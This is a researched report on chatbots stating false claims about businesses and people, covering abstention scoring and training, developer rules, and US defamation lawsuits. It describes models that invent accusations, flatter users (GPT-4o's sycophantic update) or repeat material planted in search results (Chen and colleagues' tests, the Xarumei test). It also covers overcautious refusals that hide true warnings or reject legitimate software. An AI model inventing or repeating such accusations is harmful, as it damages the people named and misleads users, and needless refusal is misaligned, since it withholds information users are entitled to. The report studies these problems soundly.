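The test was close to a worst case, because the questions contained false premises and Xarumei had no customers, licence or tax record that could contradict the stories. Still, a six-person roofing firm may have little more written about it than Xarumei did, so one detailed false page could strongly influence chatbots' answers about it. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells software for tracking how brands appear in AI answers. According to PPC Land, a critique in Search Engine Journal argued that Ahrefs had missed the real significance of its findings.

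Chatbots seem to make fewer errors about well-documented subjects. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. AI summaries above search results did worse. Fact-checkers cover state propaganda, but hardly anyone publishes a rebuttal of a false story about a local roofer.

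The risk also varies widely by model. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, inserted false material into search results and counted how often models recommended what it promoted. Across 13 models tested on 308 cases each, the rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers ensured that the models saw the material, so these rates don't measure how easily a false page gets into real search results.

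### Remedies and what they cost

The remedy for conflation is to match names to unique identifiers. Before using a passage, the software would look for a registration number, address, phone number or web domain that ties it to the right firm. In the newspaper article about Tessmore, the opening paragraph would be enough, because it names Corran. Chiang and Lee's corrected score does something similar with Wikipedia pages and catches errors that the ordinary check misses. However, they used it to grade finished text, so its effect as a filter has not been measured. The delay should be small if the provider matches pages to firms in advance. The larger drawback is that the software would have to leave out the many reviews and forum posts that contain no identifier.

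Preferring official records would help chatbots avoid repeating false claims from planted pages. In the Xarumei test, the two ChatGPT models cited the company's own FAQ in 84 percent of their answers and rarely repeated the false stories. The products compared differ in many ways, though, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of this preference. The right source for prices is the company's own website, but for accusations it is courts and regulators. Official records cover few of the things customers ask about. Models can also still misread them, since reputable sources did little to improve accuracy in the study by Xu and colleagues.

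Checking each sentence against its source addresses misreading directly. Fan and colleagues built an automatic checker that fetches the cited pages, searches up to five times per claim and decides whether the text supports it. On about 120 claims, the checker agreed with human graders 87.9 percent of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. At that rate, the checker would disagree with a human grader on one or two claims in a 13-claim summary. The searches cost about a cent per answer, and running the model costs more than that.

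A stricter checker removes more information. If Google had deleted every unsupported claim that Xu and colleagues found, it would have removed 11 percent of the text's claims. Most of those were claims the sources didn't address, and many were probably true. Oumi's stricter standard would have removed a third of all claims. Sentence checking also won't catch the Tessmore error unless the identity check comes first, and it will pass a planted claim that the model has copied accurately.

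Looking things up also takes time. OpenAI's shopping tool takes a few minutes, which suits somebody choosing a laptop but not somebody who typed a firm's name into Google. A provider could shorten the delay by checking only the claims that would do serious harm if false. If a summary made 13 claims and only the one accusation among them needed checking, the provider would check one claim instead of 13.

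Those claims should also have to meet a higher standard, such as a court record, a regulatory record or two independent reports identifying the firm. Without such a rule, a single complaint can be enough. AI products told people that the marketing agency Seer Interactive had high turnover among account managers, and the agency's *GEO Experiment* traced the claim to one bad review in 24 years. Under the higher standard, a summary could mention that one reviewer complained but could not present the complaint as fact.

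None of these studies tested such a rule, and it would suppress some true warnings, because a real fraud may appear only in customer reviews for months before any regulator acts. Suspicion can also hurt honest companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted false material in Chen and colleagues' main test, but in a side experiment it rejected a legitimate piece of software in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything.

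## When should a chatbot decline to answer?

A chatbot that declined every question about a business would never make a false claim about one, but it would be useless. A chatbot that always guesses answers too often, and the usual way of scoring language models encourages this.

### Why the usual scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of correctly guessing the year a roofing firm opened. A guess earns 0.05 points on average and an abstention earns none, so the model should guess. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best strategy under such scoring. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

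They checked ten popular tests, covering everything from difficult science questions to software repair, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much as long as the tests that developers compete on keep rewarding guesses.

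Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold, $t$, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper prints 2, evidently a slip, since its formula gives 3.) With $t = 0.9$, the penalty is $0.9/0.1 = 9$ points. A model that is 80 percent sure should answer under the first rule, because its expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points. Under the second rule, its expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$, so it should abstain.

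Examiners have long used similar penalties on people, for example in India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. The net score from Artificial Analysis, right answers minus wrong ones, is the same rule with $t = 0.5$. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the threshold openly and that the main tests should adopt this practice. A single model can in principle do best at every threshold if the threshold is stated, whereas each choice of hidden penalty favours a different model. Stating the threshold also lets an auditor check whether a model's errors fall as the threshold rises.

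The rule still penalizes a wrong opening year as heavily as an invented fraud conviction. Kalai and colleagues say a penalty that reflected real harm would be ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

### A higher threshold when a third party is at risk

That is a fair reason not to build harm into a universal test, but a provider deciding what its own chatbot may say about businesses could use rough figures. The extension to third parties below is this report's own derivation, not a result from Kalai and colleagues.

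Let $b$ be the benefit to the user of a right answer, $u$ the cost to the user of a wrong one, and $h$ the cost of a wrong one to the third party. If abstaining counts as zero, answering is worth $pb - (1-p)(u+h)$ on average. The chatbot should therefore answer only if

$$p > \frac{u+h}{b+u+h}.$$

If $b = u = 1$ and nobody else is at risk, $h$ is zero and the threshold is 0.5. If a false claim would harm the third party 18 times as much as the user, the threshold is 0.95, which corresponds to a penalty of 19 points in the scoring rule above.

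The table shows the formula applied to the four grades of error suggested earlier for audits. The values of $h$ are invented, and $b$ and $u$ are still 1.

| Claim about the firm | Cost to the firm if false ($h$) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The year it opened | 0 | 50% |
| It doesn't offer a certain service | 3 | 80% |
| It has closed | 8 | 90% |
| It settled a fraud case | 18 | 95% |

A provider that considered only its users would apply the 50 percent threshold to all four claims. Its chatbot would then state a fraud settlement to which it assigned a 60 percent probability, which is worthwhile for the average user but very harmful to the firm.

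The most important assumption is that the chatbot is well calibrated. Suppose it is 97 percent confident in a set of accusations, but only 80 percent of them are true. The rule would let it state them all, at an average value of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 19 = -3$ each, so it would do much more harm than a chatbot that stayed silent. A model can also be well calibrated on general knowledge but overconfident about small firms. Checking calibration is slow, because an auditor would need to look up several hundred accusations to tell a model that is right 97 percent of the time from one that is right 95 percent.

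The formula also assumes that harm to the firm counts as much as equal harm to the user, that abstaining does no harm, and that each claim is made on its own. But most answers contain many claims. If 13 independent claims each have a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 13 are true is about 51 percent. Applying the threshold to each claim makes more sense than applying it to the whole answer. The chatbot can then give the roofing firm's opening year and licence and leave out the lawsuit.

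### Training models to abstain

Developers can build the penalty into reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which software scores a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong one, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. It suggests a $\lambda$ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which set thresholds of 50 and 99 percent. Under the formula for third parties, $\lambda$ would be $(u+h)/b$, or 19 for the fraud settlement.

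*TruthRL* (2025) uses a one-point penalty and explains how the penalty changes what the model learns. Its training method has the model answer each question several times, then favours the answers that score above the group's average. If a model tries eight times to name the founder of a small firm, for example, training favours the attempts that score above the average of the eight.

| Response | Times given | Usual score | Usual score minus average | Score with penalty | Score with penalty minus average |
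|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 |

Under the usual scoring, the model learns nothing from this question because all eight responses get the same score. The penalty makes "I don't know" more likely next time. In the experiments, abstentions rose steadily on one group of questions and fell on another, which suggests the model was not simply learning to refuse everything.

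Training a chatbot to abstain when unsure can cause only a modest loss of correct answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) further trained Qwen3, a Chinese model, rewarding it more for expressing uncertainty than for answering wrongly. The model then abstained on 55.2 percent of PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and on 27.5 percent of GPQA, which contains difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15 percent in relative terms.

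If that limit holds for PopQA on its own, training probably prevented more wrong answers than right ones on that test. The model attempted only 44.8 percent of the questions after training, so it got at most that share right. A relative loss of under 15 percent then means that it lost fewer than eight right answers per 100 questions, while abstaining on about 55. Unless the model already abstained often before training, most of those abstentions replaced wrong answers.

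Developers can choose how cautious to make a model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different rewards for "I don't know" on several models and sets of questions. Changing the reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

But the training can also fall into what *KARL* (2026) calls an "abstention trap", which it illustrates with Llama 3.1 8B. Early in training the model is often wrong, so many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which pushes it towards abstaining. Once all its responses to a question are "I don't know", they get the same score and the model stops learning from that question, even if it could have learned to answer. Accuracy then stops improving and may fall. *KARL* tries to avoid this by adapting the reward to what the model appears to know. According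 to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), abstaining can also disable the part of training that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour.

These studies mostly train models on questions that have a known right answer. Teaching a model not to invent lawsuits requires different questions, such as "Who sued this firm?" for firms that nobody has sued, and a reward for rejecting the premise.

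Another approach is to use separate software to detect doubtful answers without changing the model. Kim and colleagues retested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detection methods flagged confident errors less often than answers that already expressed uncertainty. The methods for reducing errors worked much better when the model had the right answer stored than when no rewording of the question could produce it, as is often the case with questions about small firms.

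### Hedging, searching, refusing and blocking

A chatbot can hedge instead of abstaining, for example by saying "The firm may have settled a lawsuit in 2022." Kim and colleagues would count this as expressed uncertainty rather than a hallucination, because it warns the reader. That is reasonable for research on how models fail, but the warning may do little to help the firm.

The threshold formula shows why. Suppose a hedge makes readers half as likely to act on a claim, whether or not it is true. This halves $b$, $u$ and $h$, so the threshold stays the same, and a claim that is too doubtful to state flatly is also too doubtful to state with a hedge. Hedging helps only if it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit, for instance by sending readers to check the court records. Hedging an accusation could easily reduce the benefit more than the harm, because a homeowner with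 ten roofers to choose from can drop one on a slight suspicion. A general disclaimer below every answer is even less effective, whatever its value as a legal defence, because it doesn't identify which claim to doubt.

Searching before answering can help more than hedging because it can change how likely the claim is to be true. A chatbot that is only 60 percent sure a lawsuit exists should not mention it, but a search of court records might show whether it exists. If the search finds nothing, the chatbot should leave the lawsuit out instead of relying on memory.

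A rule against unsupported accusations applies the high threshold only where the third party has the most to lose, so the chatbot can still answer ordinary questions freely. For this to work, the software must detect accusations, including mild ones such as "customers report unfinished work". The rule also does not prevent errors that accuse nobody, such as the one about Feature Upvote's API.

The crudest policy is to block a name outright. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. Several other names triggered the same error. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose bribery but whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having gone to prison for it. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law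 professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation. These cases suggest that OpenAI added at least some of the filters after complaints.

A name filter works even if the model is badly calibrated, which is not guaranteed for any of the other policies. But it also removes every true statement about the person and affects everyone else with the same name. Filters would be worse for businesses, since blocking a name like "Summit Roofing" could prevent the chatbot from discussing dozens of unrelated firms. A firm that depends on recommendations might also prefer an occasional error to never being mentioned.

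### What developers' written rules require

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the Model Spec "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The current version, from October 29, 2026, is organised around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, who could reasonably include a roofer who loses a job over an invented lawsuit.

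None of these broad principles sets a threshold for accusations. The October 2025 version was more concrete about the danger. OpenAI (2025) gave "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an error a model might make, and noted that social media could amplify it. The suggested precautions included avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. The example did not mention businesses.

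Two other rules apply to loaded questions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would cover "Why did customers sue this roofer?" Newsroom America reports that, under the October version, models should approach questions objectively unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and shouldn't infer one from what the user seems to want to hear. A homeowner who asks "Is this roofer a scam?" should therefore get the same facts as one who asks whether the roofer is good.

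The difficult cases lie in between, such as a firm with three angry reviews and no court record. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader how to handle hard cases.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that takes a different approach, relying more on explaining reasons and describing good character than on separate rules. Under it, Claude should be honest about how confident it is in its conclusions and should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. That comes closer to the roofing firm's position, although a model that invents a lawsuit and treats it as real is not knowingly harming anybody.

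Models don't always follow written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' published rules and their models' behaviour. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, excessively flattering, which the Spec discouraged. OpenAI traced the problem partly to an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

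The same kind of signal could work against third parties. A homeowner may well give a thumbs-up to a clear but false warning about a roofer, and the roofer, who knows it is false, can't rate the answer. Published rules are still useful to outsiders. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that they give people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve", and a business could cite them when it complains.

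### The warnings that caution would hide

Chatbots that are cautious about accusations protect dishonest firms as well as honest ones, and dishonest firms have the most to gain. For example, a regulator had penalized the stock-advice firm used in the GEOHunter test. A chatbot that refused to discuss wrongdoing could not have mentioned that penalty, even to people about to trust the firm with their savings.

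An invented example shows how much a blanket refusal gives up. Suppose a perfectly calibrated chatbot could make 1,000 accusations. It is 97 percent confident in 600 of them and 60 percent confident in the other 400. As before, a true accusation scores 1 and a false one scores −19.

| Policy | True warnings given | False accusations made | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State all of them | 822 | 178 | −2,560 |
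| State those above 95% confidence | 582 | 18 | +240 |
| State none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold prevents 160 of the 178 false accusations and keeps most of the true warnings, but it also hides 240 true warnings from people who needed them.

Those people's losses may also be far larger than the table reflects. A homeowner who pays a deposit to a real fraudster loses all of it, and a heater that catches fire can kill somebody. If a true warning is worth 9 instead of 1, with the other values unchanged, the threshold falls from 95 percent to $19/28$, or about 68 percent. If it is worth 19, the threshold is 50 percent, and the chatbot should state all 1,000. So the objection is right about blanket caution, but it also counts against any single high threshold, because a warning about physical danger should need less confidence than gossip about a firm's finances.

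A chatbot can avoid much of this conflict by attributing a claim to a named source. It can report that the state licensing board suspended a roofing firm's licence in March 2025, and link to the order, instead of calling the roofer dishonest. The chatbot then needs to be confident only that the order exists and concerns this firm, which is far easier to check than the owner's honesty. It can also attribute a complaint to the single customer who made it, so the homeowner still gets the warning and can decide how much weight to give one review.

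Naming the source won't fix a mistake about identity, like the one in the Tessmore example, so the chatbot still needs to check that the source is about the right firm. Readers may also remember an accusation after they have forgotten that it came from a single anonymous review, so naming a weak source is not enough to justify a very serious accusation.

If a chatbot says "I can't discuss allegations against this firm" only when it has come across allegations, the refusal itself suggests wrongdoing. It would be fairer for the chatbot to tell the user, for every firm, which records it searched and what it found. For an honest roofer, it might report a current licence and no lawsuits under the firm's registered name in the state's court records.

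## When can the subject of a false claim sue in the United States?

A business or person that a chatbot misdescribes can sue the provider for defamation, which covers false statements that harm someone's reputation. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), law professor Eugene Volokh counted nine such lawsuits in US courts by June 2026. No reported ruling has awarded damages so far, and the provider won the one case that a judge is known to have decided on the evidence.

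### What the plaintiff has to prove

Defamation law varies by state, within limits the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment. In general, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about the plaintiff, communicated it to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm.

The roofing firm with the invented 2022 lawsuit should have little trouble showing that the chatbot's statement was false and defamatory. Court records can disprove it, and it would make customers think less of the firm. If the chatbot had only called the firm "a bit overpriced", the firm would usually have no right to sue, because that is an opinion.

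Suing over an exaggeration is harder than suing over an invention, because courts overlook small errors if the gist is true. Sergii Grybniak's 2026 lawsuits against Google and X may depend on this rule. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A judge ruled against him on registration but not on fraud, and he later settled without admitting or denying the accusations. He alleges that both companies' AI products generated claims that a federal court had found fraud or deception. The Volokh Conspiracy considers Grok's reference to the SEC's view "quite true" but its reference to a court ruling apparently incorrect.

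"Publication" in defamation law means communication to at least one person other than the subject. If the roofer asks a chatbot about the firm and nobody else sees the answer, there is no publication. The firm will usually need the provider's records to find other readers, and it can demand them only in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence.

OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT's output isn't publication, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. It made this argument in a motion to dismiss *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first of these lawsuits. Judge Tracie Cason denied the motion in January 2024 without giving reasons, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the output counts as publication.

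The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private plaintiff must usually prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The evidence of actual malice must also be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than "more likely than not". A six-person roofing firm is almost certainly a private plaintiff, and Wolf River Electric appears to be one too.

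The actual malice test is hard to apply to chatbots. A public figure suing a company must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. For a newspaper article, a court can ask what the writer and editor knew, but nobody at the provider reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. Plaintiffs therefore try to prove that somebody at the provider had received a complaint about the claim or had designed the system to make it.

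Some states, including Delaware but not Tennessee, presume harm from especially damaging statements, such as accusations of crime, under a doctrine called defamation per se. But when a statement concerns a public matter, the First Amendment bars presumed and punitive damages unless the plaintiff proves actual malice. A roofer who can prove only negligence may therefore need evidence of actual injury.

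Some plaintiffs have to argue these points in private arbitration instead of in court. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had merged information about him with that of a similarly named man convicted in a terrorism case. In 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration under Microsoft's terms of service. Many businesses have accounts with Microsoft, Google or OpenAI, so a business may have a contract with a chatbot's provider even if it took no part in the conversation that produced the false claim.

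### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes and calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". He sued OpenAI in June 2023 over an answer ChatGPT gave to one journalist, Frederick Riehl.

Riehl was researching a lawsuit in which the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, accused Washington State's attorney general of harassing it for its political views. He already had a press release and a copy of the complaint, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). When he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, it summarised them correctly. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it had no internet connection and couldn't read the document. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Walters, identified as the foundation's treasurer and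 chief financial officer, of embezzlement. The real lawsuit made no such accusation, and Walters was not a party to it.

Riehl was unlikely to be fooled. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and he had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors. ChatGPT had given him a knowledge cutoff date that was before the foundation filed its lawsuit. He established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

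On May 19, 2025, Judge Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. She gave three grounds.

The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, the test is whether a reader could reasonably understand a statement as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer that way, given the warnings, the cut-off date and ChatGPT's statement that it couldn't open the link. She also relied on the fact that Riehl had not believed the answer.

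The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would produce false statements. Cason rejected this argument because it would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful it had been. She also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and had no evidence of actual malice.

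The third ground was the lack of harm. Walters had admitted under questioning that the answer did not damage him and that he was not seeking compensation for any actual loss. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires.

A roofer with lost contracts could avoid most of these problems. The ruling on negligence probably matters most to such a firm, because it shows what evidence the firm would need. Goldman worries that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, effectively sets the standard by which courts will judge it. But a plaintiff could compare models. The study by Chen and colleagues described earlier found large differences in how often models recommended what false material promoted. An expert could use such results to argue that a provider had failed to take precautions its competitors had shown to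 be practical. That would still not prove that better precautions would have prevented the particular error.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, has sued Meta and Google over false statements about him. He settled with Meta in August 2025, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. He sued Google in Delaware that October. Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on July 24, 2026. The judge assumed Starbuck's allegations were true only to decide whether the case could continue, so he did not find that Google defamed Starbuck.

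Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, when he posted on X that Bard, an early Google chatbot, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 he complained on X again, and the employee told him she had been unable to help and had submitted her resignation. He also sent letters that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

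The lawsuit concerns 22 later outputs, dated from August 14 to October 17, 2025. Nine involve allegations of sexual misconduct, and four place Starbuck at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Another describes a shooting and a guilty plea. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented all of these claims and some of the sources it cited. Google does not contend that any of the claims are true.

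Google told reporters that most of the allegations related to Bard errors it had addressed in 2023, but the dates of the 22 outputs don't fit that account. A Google spokesperson also said that a creative user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading. That point could matter more at trial, because ordinary users are less likely to have seen the claims if Starbuck or his supporters coaxed the chatbot into making them.

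#### Who saw the statements?

Google argued that Starbuck hadn't identified who received the 22 outputs. Starbuck named nobody outside his own circle, but said that his children and colleagues had seen them and that two other people had approached him about Google's claims. One asked whether assault allegations were true, and the other believed he had taken part in the riot.

Starbuck also alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system that, by his own account, constantly made things up about him. The objection is strong because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and a precise but invented number is a typical hallucination.

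Adams nevertheless allowed the figure at this stage. The judge reasoned that Google's AI might have tracked its users, counted correctly and given the number without manipulation by Starbuck. If so, some of those users might have received the statements in the lawsuit. Starbuck will need better evidence later, most obviously from Google's own records.

#### Did anyone at Google know?

Both sides accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he had to allege actual malice. He relied on his complaints to Google and on another supposed admission by the chatbot, that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called this theory sensational but would not disregard it before discovery. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also singles it out. There is no reason in how language models work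 to think that a chatbot can report its designers' motives, so this evidence looks no better than the user count.

The letters to Google's legal department are more promising. They predate all 22 outputs, and Starbuck alleges that Google did nothing in response. But neither side gave the judge copies, so their contents are unknown. If they reported the false claim about the Capitol riot, they could help show that somebody at Google knew about it before the chatbot repeated it on August 15, 20, 21 and 27. They would be weaker evidence about the shooting, unless the chatbot had already made up that claim too. If it had not, Starbuck would have to argue that knowing a chatbot makes up crimes about a person amounts to reckless disregard for the truth of whatever it says about that person next, which Adams did not have to decide.

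#### Why Walters did not help Google

Google relied heavily on the Georgia ruling. Adams found that it did not apply, mainly because Cason, unlike the Delaware court, had evidence about what happened.

| | *Walters* | *Starbuck* |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Summary judgment, after discovery | Motion to dismiss, before discovery |
| Readers | One journalist, who did not believe the answer | Two unnamed people who asked about the claims, and allegedly many others |
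| Warnings to users | Proved by OpenAI | Asserted by Google but not in evidence |
| Complaint before the statements | None | Posts on X and two letters |
| Theory of actual malice | OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made errors | Google knew about false claims and designed the AI to make them |
| Harm | None, by Walters's own admission | Emotional distress, including fear of attack |

The states' laws also differ. Cason gave weight to the fact that Riehl didn't believe the statement, but a Delaware plaintiff doesn't have to prove that any reader believed it. Adams found that the alleged emotional distress was sufficient harm under Tennessee law, which Google wanted to apply. Google did not argue that the claim failed under Delaware law.

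The ruling is weak evidence of how Starbuck would fare at trial because Delaware has a low standard for letting a lawsuit proceed. Its courts allow a claim if success is "reasonably conceivable", which they treat as close to merely possible. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, so a federal judge might have dismissed some of the same allegations. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not need to decide whether a company is legally responsible for words its model generated.

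### Keene v. Google

A lawsuit in federal court in Illinois raises similar issues under the stricter federal standard. James Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. In that story, the FBI sends Keene, imprisoned on a drug conviction, to befriend another prisoner suspected of serial murder. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence, first for multiple unnamed convictions and later for murdering three women. Google's model may have confused him with the suspect, since both men appear in most accounts of the story.

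In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of Keene's defamation suit against Google to continue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Google had argued that AI Overviews are starting points for research, not statements of fact, and pointed to a warning that AI "may include mistakes". The parties disputed whether the warning had appeared, so the judge couldn't dismiss the case on that basis. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice. Keene's later filing indicates that the judge dismissed the part of the case that relied on one exhibit.

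In an amended complaint filed on October 14, Keene alleges that he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after June 27, and that Google privately apologised for "an unknown error". He also alleges that in June 2026 an AI Overview again stated that he was serving a life sentence. If Keene can prove the apology, it would be much better evidence of knowledge than a chatbot's confession, because it would show that people at Google had accepted that a statement was false a year before the system repeated it.

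Some of the newer statements are closer to the truth. One AI Overview allegedly called Keene a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September 2026. He denies ever being a kingpin, but Google could argue that his drug conviction makes the gist accurate. Keene seeks at least $2.5 million on the first page of his complaint and apparently $250 million later, without explaining the difference. Google had not responded to the complaint as of mid-October.

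### How much protection do warnings give?

In all three cases, the provider argued that its warnings defeat the claim. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google told the Illinois court in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts. Goldman notes that if courts generally accepted this argument, one sentence of small print would end almost every such lawsuit.

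*Walters* is narrower than that, because its conclusion depends on a reader who knew the subject and had just seen ChatGPT's message that it couldn't open the document. A homeowner searching for a roofer doesn't know the firm's history or the system's limits, and may never see the warning. Some of the summaries about Wolf River showed the warning only after a click.

Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise that the risk of error is considerable. His argument is persuasive, because a homeowner may reject a roofer over an accusation they only half believe. Providers also advertise these products as useful sources of information, which makes it hard to claim that nobody takes their answers as fact. A post listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models* quotes a warning that hallucinations may become more dangerous as models improve, because users come to trust models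 that give them accurate answers.

AEI (2025) argues that the Georgia ruling creates good incentives because Cason's reasoning encourages companies both to warn users repeatedly and to work on reducing errors. It adds that somebody defamed by a chatbot is more likely to win a suit against a newspaper that prints the false claim than against the chatbot's maker. The incentive to reduce errors is valuable, but the incentive to warn is less so, since a warning takes almost no effort to add and may leave the error rate unchanged. And the homeowner who reads a chatbot's false claim about the roofing firm isn't going to publish it, so the firm has no newspaper to sue.

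Courts should probably give more weight to a specific warning, such as ChatGPT's message that it couldn't open the document, than to a general disclaimer.

### Does Section 230 protect providers?

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". This is why Google generally isn't liable for listing a defamatory website in its search results. The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot company therefore depends on whether the company helped create the chatbot's answer.

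*Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* (Volokh, 2023) argues that Section 230 does not cover text that a model composes itself. No website had accused Walters of embezzlement in the foundation's lawsuit, so the law had no other author to hold responsible. The model learned its vocabulary from other people's writing, but so do human writers, who are still responsible for their libels. Starbuck's lawyer takes the same position in *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated content, but his remark was not a ruling.

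The lawyer Jess Miers argued the opposite in Techdirt in 2023. She compared a chatbot to a search engine, because its output depends on a user's request and on text that other people wrote, and the provider contributes only a general-purpose algorithm. Courts have protected automated excerpts before. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google after a search result placed words about indecency with a child next to Colin O'Kroley's name. The words appeared there because the source page listed two unrelated court cases one after the other.

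O'Kroley's case closely resembles conflation, but Google had only shortened someone else's text and had not written a new sentence stating that he committed the crime. The comparison with search works best when an AI Overview copies a false sentence from a website, less well when it faithfully paraphrases a false page, and badly when the model invents the accusation.

If courts draw the line there, a provider might escape liability for repeating a planted story about the roofing firm but not for inventing the same story, although the firm would lose the same customers either way. The firm could in principle sue whoever planted the story, but that person may be anonymous or abroad.

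None of the defamation rulings above decides the issue. Cason ruled for OpenAI on ordinary defamation principles, and Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck. *Bouck*, a somewhat related decision about advertising, allowed a lawsuit to continue on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). That ruling was also on a motion to dismiss, and it does not bind other courts. Quinn Emanuel sees plaintiffs reframing their claims to avoid Section 230, not courts generally retreating from the law.

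### False claims about products

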